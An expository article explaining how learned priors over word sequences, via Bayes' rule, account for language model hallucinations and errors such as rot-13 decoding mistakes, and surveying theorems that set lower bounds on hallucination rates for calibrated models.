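# Learned priors over word sequences as an explanation of language model hallucination and reasoning errors

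## Background: text probabilities, Bayes' rule and hallucination

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that take in text and generate a continuation. They sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose or make mistakes on tasks as simple as counting the words in a list. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) set out one explanation for both kinds of error. During training, a model learns which sequences of words are common. When it answers a question, it leans towards common sequences, so it tends to go wrong when the correct answer is an uncommon one. Statisticians call an expectation held before seeing the evidence a prior, and they combine it with the evidence using a formula called Bayes' rule. The hypothesis is that language models answer as if they applied this formula with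 a prior over word sequences.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Frequent words take fewer tokens than rare ones. Storing every word and each of its variants separately would require a much larger network, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*.

Given some text, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which are the model's probabilities for the next token. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, a good model gives high probability to "letter" or "book" after "I wrote a", and low probability to "waffle" or "the".

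The model gets these probabilities from its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. In training, the model predicts the next word at every position in a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable in the same context. Most of the text comes from the internet, so learning to predict it well involves learning many other things. For example, a model that predicts well what follows "17 + 34 =" has learned some arithmetic.

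Probabilities for single tokens also fix a probability for any whole text, by the chain rule of probability. Take the sentence "Dogs chase cats", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these (invented) values:

- "Dogs" as the first word: 0.01
- "chase" after "Dogs": 0.05
- "cats" after "Dogs chase": 0.2

The probability of the sequence is the product, 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. If the model gives "cellos" a probability of only 0.00001 after "Dogs chase", then "Dogs chase cellos" has a probability of five in a billion, 20,000 times lower. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In base 10, the first sentence has a log probability of −2 − 1.3 − 0.7 = −4. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most 1, so long texts have low probabilities whatever they contain, and only texts of about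 the same length can be compared fairly.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The chain rule lets the same distribution predict the next word of a text someone else is writing or generate a new text from scratch. They illustrate the different requirements of these two uses with a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up the whole sentence has almost certainly written something false, even if the sentence looks ordinary.

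### From probabilities to answers

To generate text by sampling, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. *EMTeC* (2024), a study of how people read machine-generated text, describes this loop.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses each token. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly over the vocabulary. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. McCoy and colleagues ran all their models at temperature zero, so random sampling cannot explain the errors they found.

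At temperature zero, the program can still miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.3, while a second opening token has probability 0.4 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.9. The program picks the first token because it is more probable, and produces a text with probability 0.18, although the text starting with the second token has probability 0.36.

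Few people use a model trained only to predict the next token. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call such a model a completion machine in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. If asked a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore add post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores higher.

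McCoy and colleagues leave post-training out of their analysis because the prediction phase is much longer, and they conjecture that it therefore shapes a model more. But post-training does change the probabilities a model assigns. OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show worse calibration after reinforcement learning, meaning that the model's probabilities were a less accurate guide to how often it was right. The probabilities a chatbot assigns to answers therefore reflect more than word statistics.

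A *deterministic task*, such as reversing a list, has exactly one correct answer, which a fixed procedure can find. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *In-context learning* means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. A model that continues "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:" with "maison" has inferred from two examples that the task is translation into French.

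### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how probable a hypothesis H is once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. The divisor P(E) is the same for every hypothesis and makes the posteriors sum to 1.

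Suppose a birdwatcher glimpses a small brown bird in a hedge at dusk. From long experience she knows that 99 in 100 such birds in this hedge are sparrows and one is a bunting. She thinks she sees a pale stripe, which buntings have and these sparrows lack. In this light she would notice the stripe on 90% of buntings, but she would also imagine one on 5% of sparrows. The probability that she has seen a bunting is

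(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

Her evidence favours the bunting, and the bird is still probably a sparrow.

The same calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of one probability to another:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of bunting to sparrow are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, meaning a glimpse of a stripe is 18 times as probable with a bunting as with a sparrow. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is again a probability of about 0.15. If we take logarithms to get log-odds, the prior and the evidence add instead of multiplying. In base 10 the prior contributes −2.00 and the glimpse +1.26. The total is −0.74, which is below zero, so the sparrow is more likely.

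If she sees the bird at noon instead, she would imagine a stripe on only one sparrow in a thousand. The likelihood ratio rises to 900 and its logarithm to 2.95. With the same prior, the total becomes +0.95, and the odds are about 9 to 1 for the bunting. If she never imagined stripes, a single clear sighting of one would prove the bird was a bunting, however rare buntings are.

McCoy and colleagues derive their predictions by treating a model's candidate answers like the birds and the prompt like the glimpse. The prior is then how probable an answer is before the prompt's specific content is considered, and the likelihood, P(input | output), is how well a candidate answer fits that content. "Likelihood" always has this narrower sense here, rather than its everyday meaning of probability. Researchers need a measurable stand-in for the prior, and they mostly use output probability, which is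 how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, ignoring the task. McCoy and colleagues estimated it with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Later, when people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, it came to mean mainly fluent text that is factually wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and gives an example of the disagreement. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character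 with no real address. A summarisation researcher may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher who works on factual questions may not, because it is true.

Huang and colleagues give the two senses separate names. A *factuality* hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from the instruction or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. This second class includes algebra mistakes. In one of their examples, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. Kalai and Vempala point out that others would call such mistakes reasoning or arithmetic errors rather than hallucinations. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues,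 2025) uses the word most broadly, for any error a language model makes.

Liu and colleagues propose to end the confusion by making each study declare its standard of truth. The standard consists of a reference "world", which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false by that standard. The proposal would at least make clear when two studies are measuring different things. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that a 2024 audit of 103 publications, with a survey of 171 practitioners, found that definitions drift and that researchers' definitions differ from how the people affected experience the problem. Some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" because it implies misperception, when in their view a language model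 produces text without regard to whether it is true.

In its plainest sense, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported, while miscounts and faulty deductions are called reasoning errors. The learned-prior hypothesis offers an explanation for both. Liu and colleagues illustrate hallucination with the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which in fact went to Jon Fosse. Journalists had named Murakami as a favourite for years, so his name and the prize often occur together in print, and a system that relied on word statistics could easily name him as the winner.

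For the second, Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 the coded word "jogjefm" and asked it to move each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model wrote out all seven letters correctly, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield". The first token of "infidel" is "inf", but the model produced the more common token "in" and continued with "field". Since it had already decoded every letter, an inability to decode the word cannot explain the error.

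### Two readings of the hypothesis

"The model answers by Bayes' rule" can mean two things. On the *as-if reading*, the model makes the errors that Bayes' rule with a text prior would predict, whatever happens inside the network. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) claim only this in *Embers of Autoregression*, the preprint of their study, and say in a footnote that they do not claim that models compute a likelihood and a prior. They describe the problem that models are trained to solve and the behaviour to expect from a system that solves it, but leave open how it does so. A second birdwatcher who has never heard of Bayes but says "sparrow" whenever the light is poor will miss buntings at dusk, just as the first one does.

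On the *strict reading*, the model's predictions actually follow the rules of Bayesian inference. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) asks whether a model's predictions amount to "coherent Bayesian updating under a latent prior", where a latent prior is one that nobody wrote down and that researchers can only infer from behaviour. This is a much stronger claim, and experimenters can check its consequences. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a headache drug trial in which the order of the patients carries no information. A Bayesian predictor that treats the patients accordingly must give the same forecast for the next patient whatever the order of the earlier results, whereas the second birdwatcher's rule of thumb may give different forecasts for different orders.

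The word "prior" also means different things in the two lines of research. McCoy and colleagues use it for a distribution over answers as pieces of text. In the drug trial it is a distribution over hidden facts about the data, such as how often the drug works, and has little to do with the text of the answer. A model could therefore fail the test on the trial data and still make its mistakes where the correct answer is improbable text.

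## The argument from Bayes' rule

McCoy and colleagues derive the as-if reading from Bayes' rule, using shift ciphers as a running example. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?", and the reader decodes it by moving every letter back one place. Members of puzzle forums often write hints in rot-13 ("rotate by 13"), a shift of 13, so that nobody reads them by accident.

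A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, and one simple procedure decodes them all. Decoding is therefore deterministic, and a program that followed the procedure would decode nonsense as accurately as ordinary text.

### From the rule to the error

Suppose that a model, given an input, should produce the most probable output. With a cipher, the input is the prompt containing the encoded message and the output is the decoded text. The model should then choose the output that maximises P(output | input), which Bayes' rule rewrites as

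P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

Since P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, the best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood, P(input | output), is here the probability of this encoded text if the candidate were the original message.

In a deterministic task, a perfect likelihood makes the prior irrelevant. Rot-13 turns only "chanted" into "punagrq", so the likelihood of "punagrq" is 1 given "chanted" and 0 given any other word, which rules out every other word however high its prior. Counting works almost the same way. A particular list of 29 items has a small likelihood given the answer "29", because many other lists also have 29 items, but its likelihood given "30" is zero.

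A trained network does not have a perfect likelihood. It has learned the cipher from a limited number of examples, and the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. If every output has some probability given the input, Bayes' rule implies that every output also has a likelihood above zero. Several candidates stay possible, and the prior affects how they rank. A wrong answer *w* comes out ahead of the right answer *r* when

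P(*w*) / P(*r*) > P(input | *r*) / P(input | *w*)

The left side measures how much more probable the wrong answer is as text, and the right side measures how much better the right answer fits the input. A slightly imperfect likelihood does not cause a mistake by itself, because the right side is still very large. The model makes a mistake only when the evidence is weak enough, or the right answer improbable enough as text, for the inequality to hold.

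### "Chanted" and "changed"

McCoy and colleagues tested whether models make this kind of mistake. They took probable sentences from a news site and changed one word in each by hand. The new word was grammatical but unlikely, and at most two single-letter edits away from the old one. They then encoded the sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor GPT-3.5 to decode them. Both models produced the original sentence more often than the correct one. In these errors, "their owl" became "their own" and "otters" became "others". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons".

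In rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose that, given GPT-4's imperfect grasp of the cipher, the string it received is 30 times as probable if the original word was "chanted" as if it was "changed". Suppose also that "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence. Both numbers are invented. The posterior odds are then 100 to 30 in favour of "changed", or about 3.3 to 1, so the wrong word has a probability of about 77%. In base-10 log-odds, the prior contributes +2.00 towards "changed" and the evidence −1.48, for a total of +0.52.

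Now suppose more practice with rot-13 raised the likelihood odds from 30:1 to 1,000:1, again an invented figure. With the same prior, the posterior odds are 10:1 in favour of "chanted", so the right word has a probability of about 91%.

Answering "changed" in the first case is reasonable for a system that cannot decode the cipher more precisely. In ordinary text, evidence this unclear would come from "changed" about 77% of the time. The test sentences differ from ordinary text because the researchers deliberately put an unlikely word into each one. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same tendency to favor likely words is useful when it leads a model to correct a typing error.

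### When the input gives almost no evidence

Some cipher shifts are so rare that a model can hardly decode them. The likelihood is then about the same for every candidate text. Multiplying every prior probability by about the same number barely changes their proportions, so the posterior is close to the prior. In effect the model samples from its prior, in which well-known sentences are among the most probable texts.

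McCoy and colleagues found such sentences among GPT-4's answers to messages with a shift of 10. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". For another message it gave a motivational saying often credited to Aristotle, and for a third a variation on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". These answers also show that the likelihood was not completely flat. The instructions were the same each time and the temperature was zero, so a model that got nothing from the encoded text should have given the same answer to every message.

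Other errors are not explained by a prior over text in general. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as a sentence about a "decryption" that was "engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so McCoy and colleagues conclude that the unconditional probability of the output cannot explain the error. They attribute it to the instructions, which mention ciphers and decoding and so make related words more probable in the answer.

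Bayes' rule can accommodate this if the prior depends on the instructions as well. Write *t* for the instructions and *m* for the encoded message:

P(output | *t*, *m*) ∝ P(*m* | output, *t*) × P(output | *t*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is now the probability of an answer after the model has read the instructions but before it has read the message. Given the instructions for a cipher task, "decryption" may well be a probable word, so an estimate of the prior from ordinary text, without the instructions, is only an approximation.

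### Three predictions

McCoy and colleagues draw three predictions from this analysis. The first is that accuracy should fall as the correct answer becomes less probable as text (lower output probability), even when the task is deterministic, because the left side of the inequality grows.

Task frequency affects the likelihood term. Rot-12 requires the same procedure as rot-13, but rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text. A model has seen few examples of rot-12, so its likelihood estimates should be noisy. The correct answer then has a smaller advantage over the wrong ones, and the model should make more mistakes than on rot-13.

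The probability of the input should matter for a similar reason. The encoded form of "time" probably appears more often in a model's training data than that of "emit", so the model may have learned less about how to encode or decode "emit".

McCoy and colleagues expect the effect of input probability to be the weakest. Output probability should matter whenever the model has any uncertainty about the answer, and networks are rarely certain. Input probability should matter only when a model needs to have seen a particular input in order to handle it. Neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones, so a model that has learned rot-13 as a rule can encode a word it has never seen encoded. But a birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model can give the singer Carrie Underwood's birthday, 10 March 1983, only if it has seen the date in training. Accuracy on birthdays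 should therefore depend heavily on how often a person's name appears in the training text.

McCoy and colleagues expect task frequency to have a more consistent effect than input probability, because transferring a skill to a new task is harder for a network than applying it to a new input. They conjecture that when input probability affects performance on a rule-governed task such as rot-13, the model has partly memorised words with their encoded forms instead of learning the rule.

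Rot-13 also allows a comparison between the effects of input and output probability. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 twice restores the original, and encoding and decoding are the same function. Decoding turns improbable strings into English, while encoding does the reverse. If output probability matters more than input probability, decoding should be easier. Both GPT models did decode more accurately than they encoded.

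Text length complicates this result. In the researchers' data, the encoded sentences averaged about 46 tokens and the English ones about 20, so a model has more than twice as many chances to make an error when it encodes. Reversing the order of the words in a sentence is also its own inverse, and both versions took about 20 tokens. The models again did better when the output was normal English, which is stronger evidence for the prediction because the lengths were similar.

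### Reasoning from what a system was trained to do

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. Their preprint gives an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, while the related scrub jays rely much less on stored food. A biologist who knew only this would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and experiments have shown that they do.

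The method has its roots in cognitive science. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. He called the first the computational level. In 1987, Roger Shepard studied generalisation at this level. An animal that has eaten one berry safely must judge whether a similar berry is safe too, and Shepard derived from that problem how quickly generalisation should fall off as things become less alike. John Anderson (1990) proposed describing the problem by a system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these correspond to next-word prediction, internet text and the network's architecture.

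Griffiths, Zhu, Grant and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* that Bayesian models and neural networks describe a system at different levels and are compatible. To apply to a network, the argument from Bayes' rule only has to correctly describe the problem the network is trained to solve and how close the network comes to a solution.

The approach can suggest tests that researchers might otherwise overlook. The obvious way to test a model on rot-13 is to have it decode sentences taken from newspapers or books. Nearly all of these are probable text, so a model could score well and still fail on improbable messages. McCoy and colleagues argue that testers are likely to miss this because people don't normally connect ciphers with the probability of the message.

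The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 against assuming that every trait of an organism is an adaptation. McCoy and colleagues similarly accept that explanations from goals can be incomplete or misleading, and they do not expect to explain every property of language models this way. They predict only that one task or example is harder for a model than another, never that a model cannot do it. A better prompt or a larger model may therefore raise accuracy on both without contradicting their predictions. If a model gets nearly everything right, there are too few errors to test the predictions, so the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models fail fairly often.

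### An identity cannot predict errors

A serious objection to the argument is that Bayes' rule holds for any probabilities. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, since the probability of an input and an output occurring together equals both P(output | input) × P(input) and P(input | output) × P(output). Anyone can therefore write the probability of a system's answer in terms of a likelihood and a prior, however the system works.

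A defender of the Bayesian account could also explain a model with the opposite habit, which decodes "changed" as "chanted". If the prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of "changed", the defender need only say that this model's likelihood favoured "chanted" by more than 100 to 1. If researchers may choose both the prior and the likelihood after seeing the answers, no error can count against the account.

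Researchers can test the account by measuring the prior independently of the model's errors and using it to predict where those errors will fall, provided they assume that mistakes in the likelihood do not happen to cancel the prior. Such a test could find that accuracy is unrelated to output probability. When McCoy and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3 on forming acronyms from lists of words, they found no statistically significant effect of output probability on accuracy, though they did find one for the other models they tested on acronyms.

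Even if accuracy is lower on rare words, as predicted, the cause could be either their lower prior or a less accurate likelihood, since the model has also seldom seen their encoded forms. The one-word changes help separate these causes because they also test a prediction about which mistake the model will make. Lack of practice with "chanted" would explain why a model gets the word wrong, but not by itself why the model so often produces the more probable neighbour.

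### Measuring the prior

McCoy and colleagues scored sentences and words by their log probability under GPT-2. This measure has the great advantage of working for any string, including sentences that nobody has ever written. In the preprint's rot-13 experiment, the English sentences fell into three groups, from normal news prose down to shuffled words, with average log probabilities of −58, −86 and −145. Length cannot explain the differences, because all three groups had the same average length. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical sentence in the middle group is more than a trillion times less probable than one in the top group, or about four times less probable per token. The average log probabilities of the encoded inputs differed by only about 4 between the groups.

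GPT-2's estimates also depend on how the researcher presents the text. To score single words, McCoy and colleagues placed each one in the sentence *The word is "..."* and included the closing quotation mark because it marks the end of the word. A different sentence might have produced a somewhat different ranking. GPT-2's training data also differed from that of the models under test.

Corpus counts do not rely on a second model. For the counting tasks, the researchers tallied how often each number appears in the first billion words of C4, a public collection of web text. They then picked out the twelve numbers, including 30, 45 and 100, that appear at least twice as often as each of the two numbers below and the two above. Comparing these with their neighbours separates the effect of how common a number is from the effect of how large it is, which matters because longer lists are harder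 to count.

Counting works less well for longer texts, since most sentences appear in a corpus once or never. Counting how often a task appears is also laborious, because people rarely label text as an instance of a task. To estimate how common each shift cipher is, McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for phrases such as "rot-2" and checked the results by hand, discarding passages about a gene called ROT2. They also tried searching for common words in encoded form, but this produced false matches. For example, "rsno" is an encoding of "stop", but it appeared in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

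C4 may also differ from the text a company used to train its model. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents. This is plausible because rot-13 appears mostly on forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. But the same explanation could account for almost any mismatch between counts and accuracy, so it needs evidence from a model whose training text is public.

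Zhang and colleagues instead measured the prior in the model they were testing, Llama 3. They kept the prompt as close as possible to the real cipher prompt but told the model to guess the answer before seeing the encoded text. They recorded its score for the first token of each word in a large set of English words. Unlike GPT-2's log probability or a corpus count, this measure includes the effects of the instructions and post-training, so it can reflect a raised probability for words such as "decryption".

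However, the first token's score is a crude guide to the whole word, because the score for "in" applies equally to "infield" and to every other word that starts with that token. This measure is also less independent of the errors than the other two, because the same network produces both the measure and the errors. It can show that a model is biased towards an answer, but not that the answer's frequency in text is the reason. Researchers also need an outside measure, such as corpus counts, to establish that.

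Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapt a method from research on people in which each answer is used to generate the data for the next question. An experimenter might show a model ten coin tosses, ask how often the coin lands heads, simulate ten new tosses of a coin with that bias, and ask again about the results. If every answer is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, the answers eventually appear in proportion to their prior probabilities, whatever the first tosses were. The method therefore relies on the model behaving as a Bayesian, which it does under the strict reading but may not under an as-if account.

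### Other ways to get the same errors

Even a good measure of the prior would not show that next-word prediction in particular causes the errors. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. RoBERTa, which they used to construct some of their test sentences, learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, but it also had to learn which sequences are common. McCoy and colleagues also think that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on frequent tasks than on rare ones.

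People show some of the same effects. They process probable sentences more easily than improbable ones, and in at least some cases they do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to these factors than language models, because people can hold a rule in working memory and apply it step by step to any message. They did not give people the same tasks, so this is untested.

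## Mathematical proofs that text predictors make errors

McCoy and colleagues predict which answers a model will get wrong, but not how many. Other researchers have proved lower bounds on the error rate of any system that fits a distribution of text well. They mostly assume ideal conditions, including training text with no false statements, so that bad data cannot cause the errors they derive.

### Facts without a pattern

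Kalai and Vempala divide facts into two kinds. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a learner can pick up. Arbitrary facts, such as where a particular woman had lunch last Tuesday, do not follow from anything else in the training text. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts and assumes a simplified setting. The training text consists of *n* documents drawn independently from one unchanging source. Each document contains at most one fact, every fact is true, and the model generates statements without a prompt.

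Some true statements from this source will be missing from the training text. Statisticians call their total probability the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing's estimator approximates it with the share of items in the sample that occur exactly once. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only ones of their species she has caught, about 5% of her future catches should be species new to her.

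The theorem also needs a definition of calibration for generated text. A model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the pieces of information to which it gives a probability of about *z* have an average probability of about *z* in the source. Kalai and Vempala apply this definition to pieces of information instead of tokens because a fact can be worded in many ways. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but produce mostly gibberish.

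Suppose the missing mass is 20%. A model that only repeats its training text never produces a falsehood, but it gives zero probability to statements that make up a fifth of the source, so it is not calibrated. A calibrated model has to give at least roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

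With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The last two terms are small when there are many falsehoods and the training set is large. The proof also assumes regularity, which means that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true given the training text.

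The bound gives different rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. It should invent far fewer titles of research articles, because authors advertise their work and most titles appear in several places. But models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theorem does not explain this and suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity.

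Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove within the same framework that even an uncalibrated model can avoid these errors only by never generating a statement outside its training text. Suppose that at most 1,000 of a billion unseen statements are true. If all are equally likely to be true, each has at most a one-in-a-million chance. Their bound then implies, with 99% confidence, that at least 99.99% of the probability a model gives to new statements goes to false ones.

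A figure that extreme depends on the regularity assumption. A correct sum that nobody has written down before is also a new statement, but a model that has learned addition should assign it a higher probability than an incorrect one. Das and Srivastava tested their result on small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each sentence could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual truth.

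### Generation as a yes-or-no question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to prompts, to the answer "I don't know" and to errors of every kind. It does this by comparing the task of generating text with the task of labeling text as valid or not. In the labeling task, half of the texts are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

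Any language model can serve as the judge. Write |*E*| for the number of possible errors and |*V*| for the number of valid texts. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at the threshold as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the total the training distribution gives them.

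The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. An error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model but makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate. A valid text that the judge rejects has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| under the model, so all such texts together have at most |*V*|/|*E*|. But a calibrated model assigns the rejected texts the same total probability as the training distribution does, and the part of that total not assigned to valid texts falls on errors.

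Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and renormalising would reduce the cross-entropy. When no such adjustment helps, δ is zero. This reasoning holds for any method of fitting a distribution to text. Kalai and colleagues stress that it does not depend on generating one word at a time, which people also do when they speak.

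### Birthdays of which one fifth appear once

Suppose that a model has to answer questions about people's birthdays, that 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training, and that the training text always gives a date when a birthday comes up. For an unseen person, a calibrated model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the judge's threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that threshold, the judge rejects all 365 dates, including the right one.

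In the judging test, half of the texts are valid, and the judge wrongly rejects 20% of those. If it gets everything else right, its misjudgement rate is 10%. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is

2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195

The model's real error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.1995, which is only slightly higher.

A developer cannot count the birthdays that are missing from the training text, but can count the ones that appear once. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of prompts that occur exactly once with an actual answer, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For birthdays, their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

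error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 18% with 100 million training examples and less than 8% with a million. With 10,000 examples the result is negative, so the theorem sets no limit. The simpler claim that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once in the training data is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the minimum in this setting cannot be much higher than that.

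The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If 20 people appear once each and four celebrities appear 20 times each, the singleton rate is 20 out of 100, although 20 of the 24 people are singletons. The theorem predicts errors about people who never appeared in training, not about these 20. The singletons help to estimate what share of future questions will be about those unseen people. A model that remembered every birthday it had seen once would therefore still be subject to the bound, and measurements of how accuracy rises with the number of times a fact appears do not test it.

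A model that answered "I don't know" about every unseen person would make no errors, but it would be miscalibrated, with a δ of about 0.2, which lowers the bound to zero or below. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because a model that fits the text well gives this answer about as often as the text does, whether or not it has seen the birthday in question.

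*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns that give some support to Kalai and Vempala's prediction. Varying the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as predicted. In simulations, the experimenters control which statements are true and how often each one appears, but nobody has a comparable count for the arbitrary facts in a commercial model's training text.

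### Models that cannot represent the answer

A model can also misjudge answers that follow a clear pattern if it belongs to a family that cannot represent that pattern. More data does not remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", whose right completions are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both prompts, so it gives the same probabilities after both. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only two completions, the model is wrong at least half of the time.

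Large language models have similar trouble counting letters, because they receive tokens instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. One way to split the word into tokens is D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides most of the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

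This part of the theory covers deterministic tasks, which Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not. But the bound depends on how well the best model in the family can classify outputs as valid or invalid, and researchers rarely know that for a large network. They can calculate the bound in the trigram example because a trigram model is simple enough to analyse completely.

### What post-training does to calibration

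By the same bound, a model that makes few errors on arbitrary facts must be poorly calibrated. Post-training that reduces hallucination should therefore damage calibration. As an example, Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4, which got worse after reinforcement learning.

The curves are weak evidence for it, though. On a multiple-choice test the model only divides its probability among the letters A to D, while the theorem is about freely generated statements. Reinforcement learning also changes a model in many other ways, and a model can lose calibration without becoming more accurate. For example, a model that goes from giving each date a probability of 1/365 to giving one wrong date a probability of 1 becomes less calibrated and makes slightly more errors.

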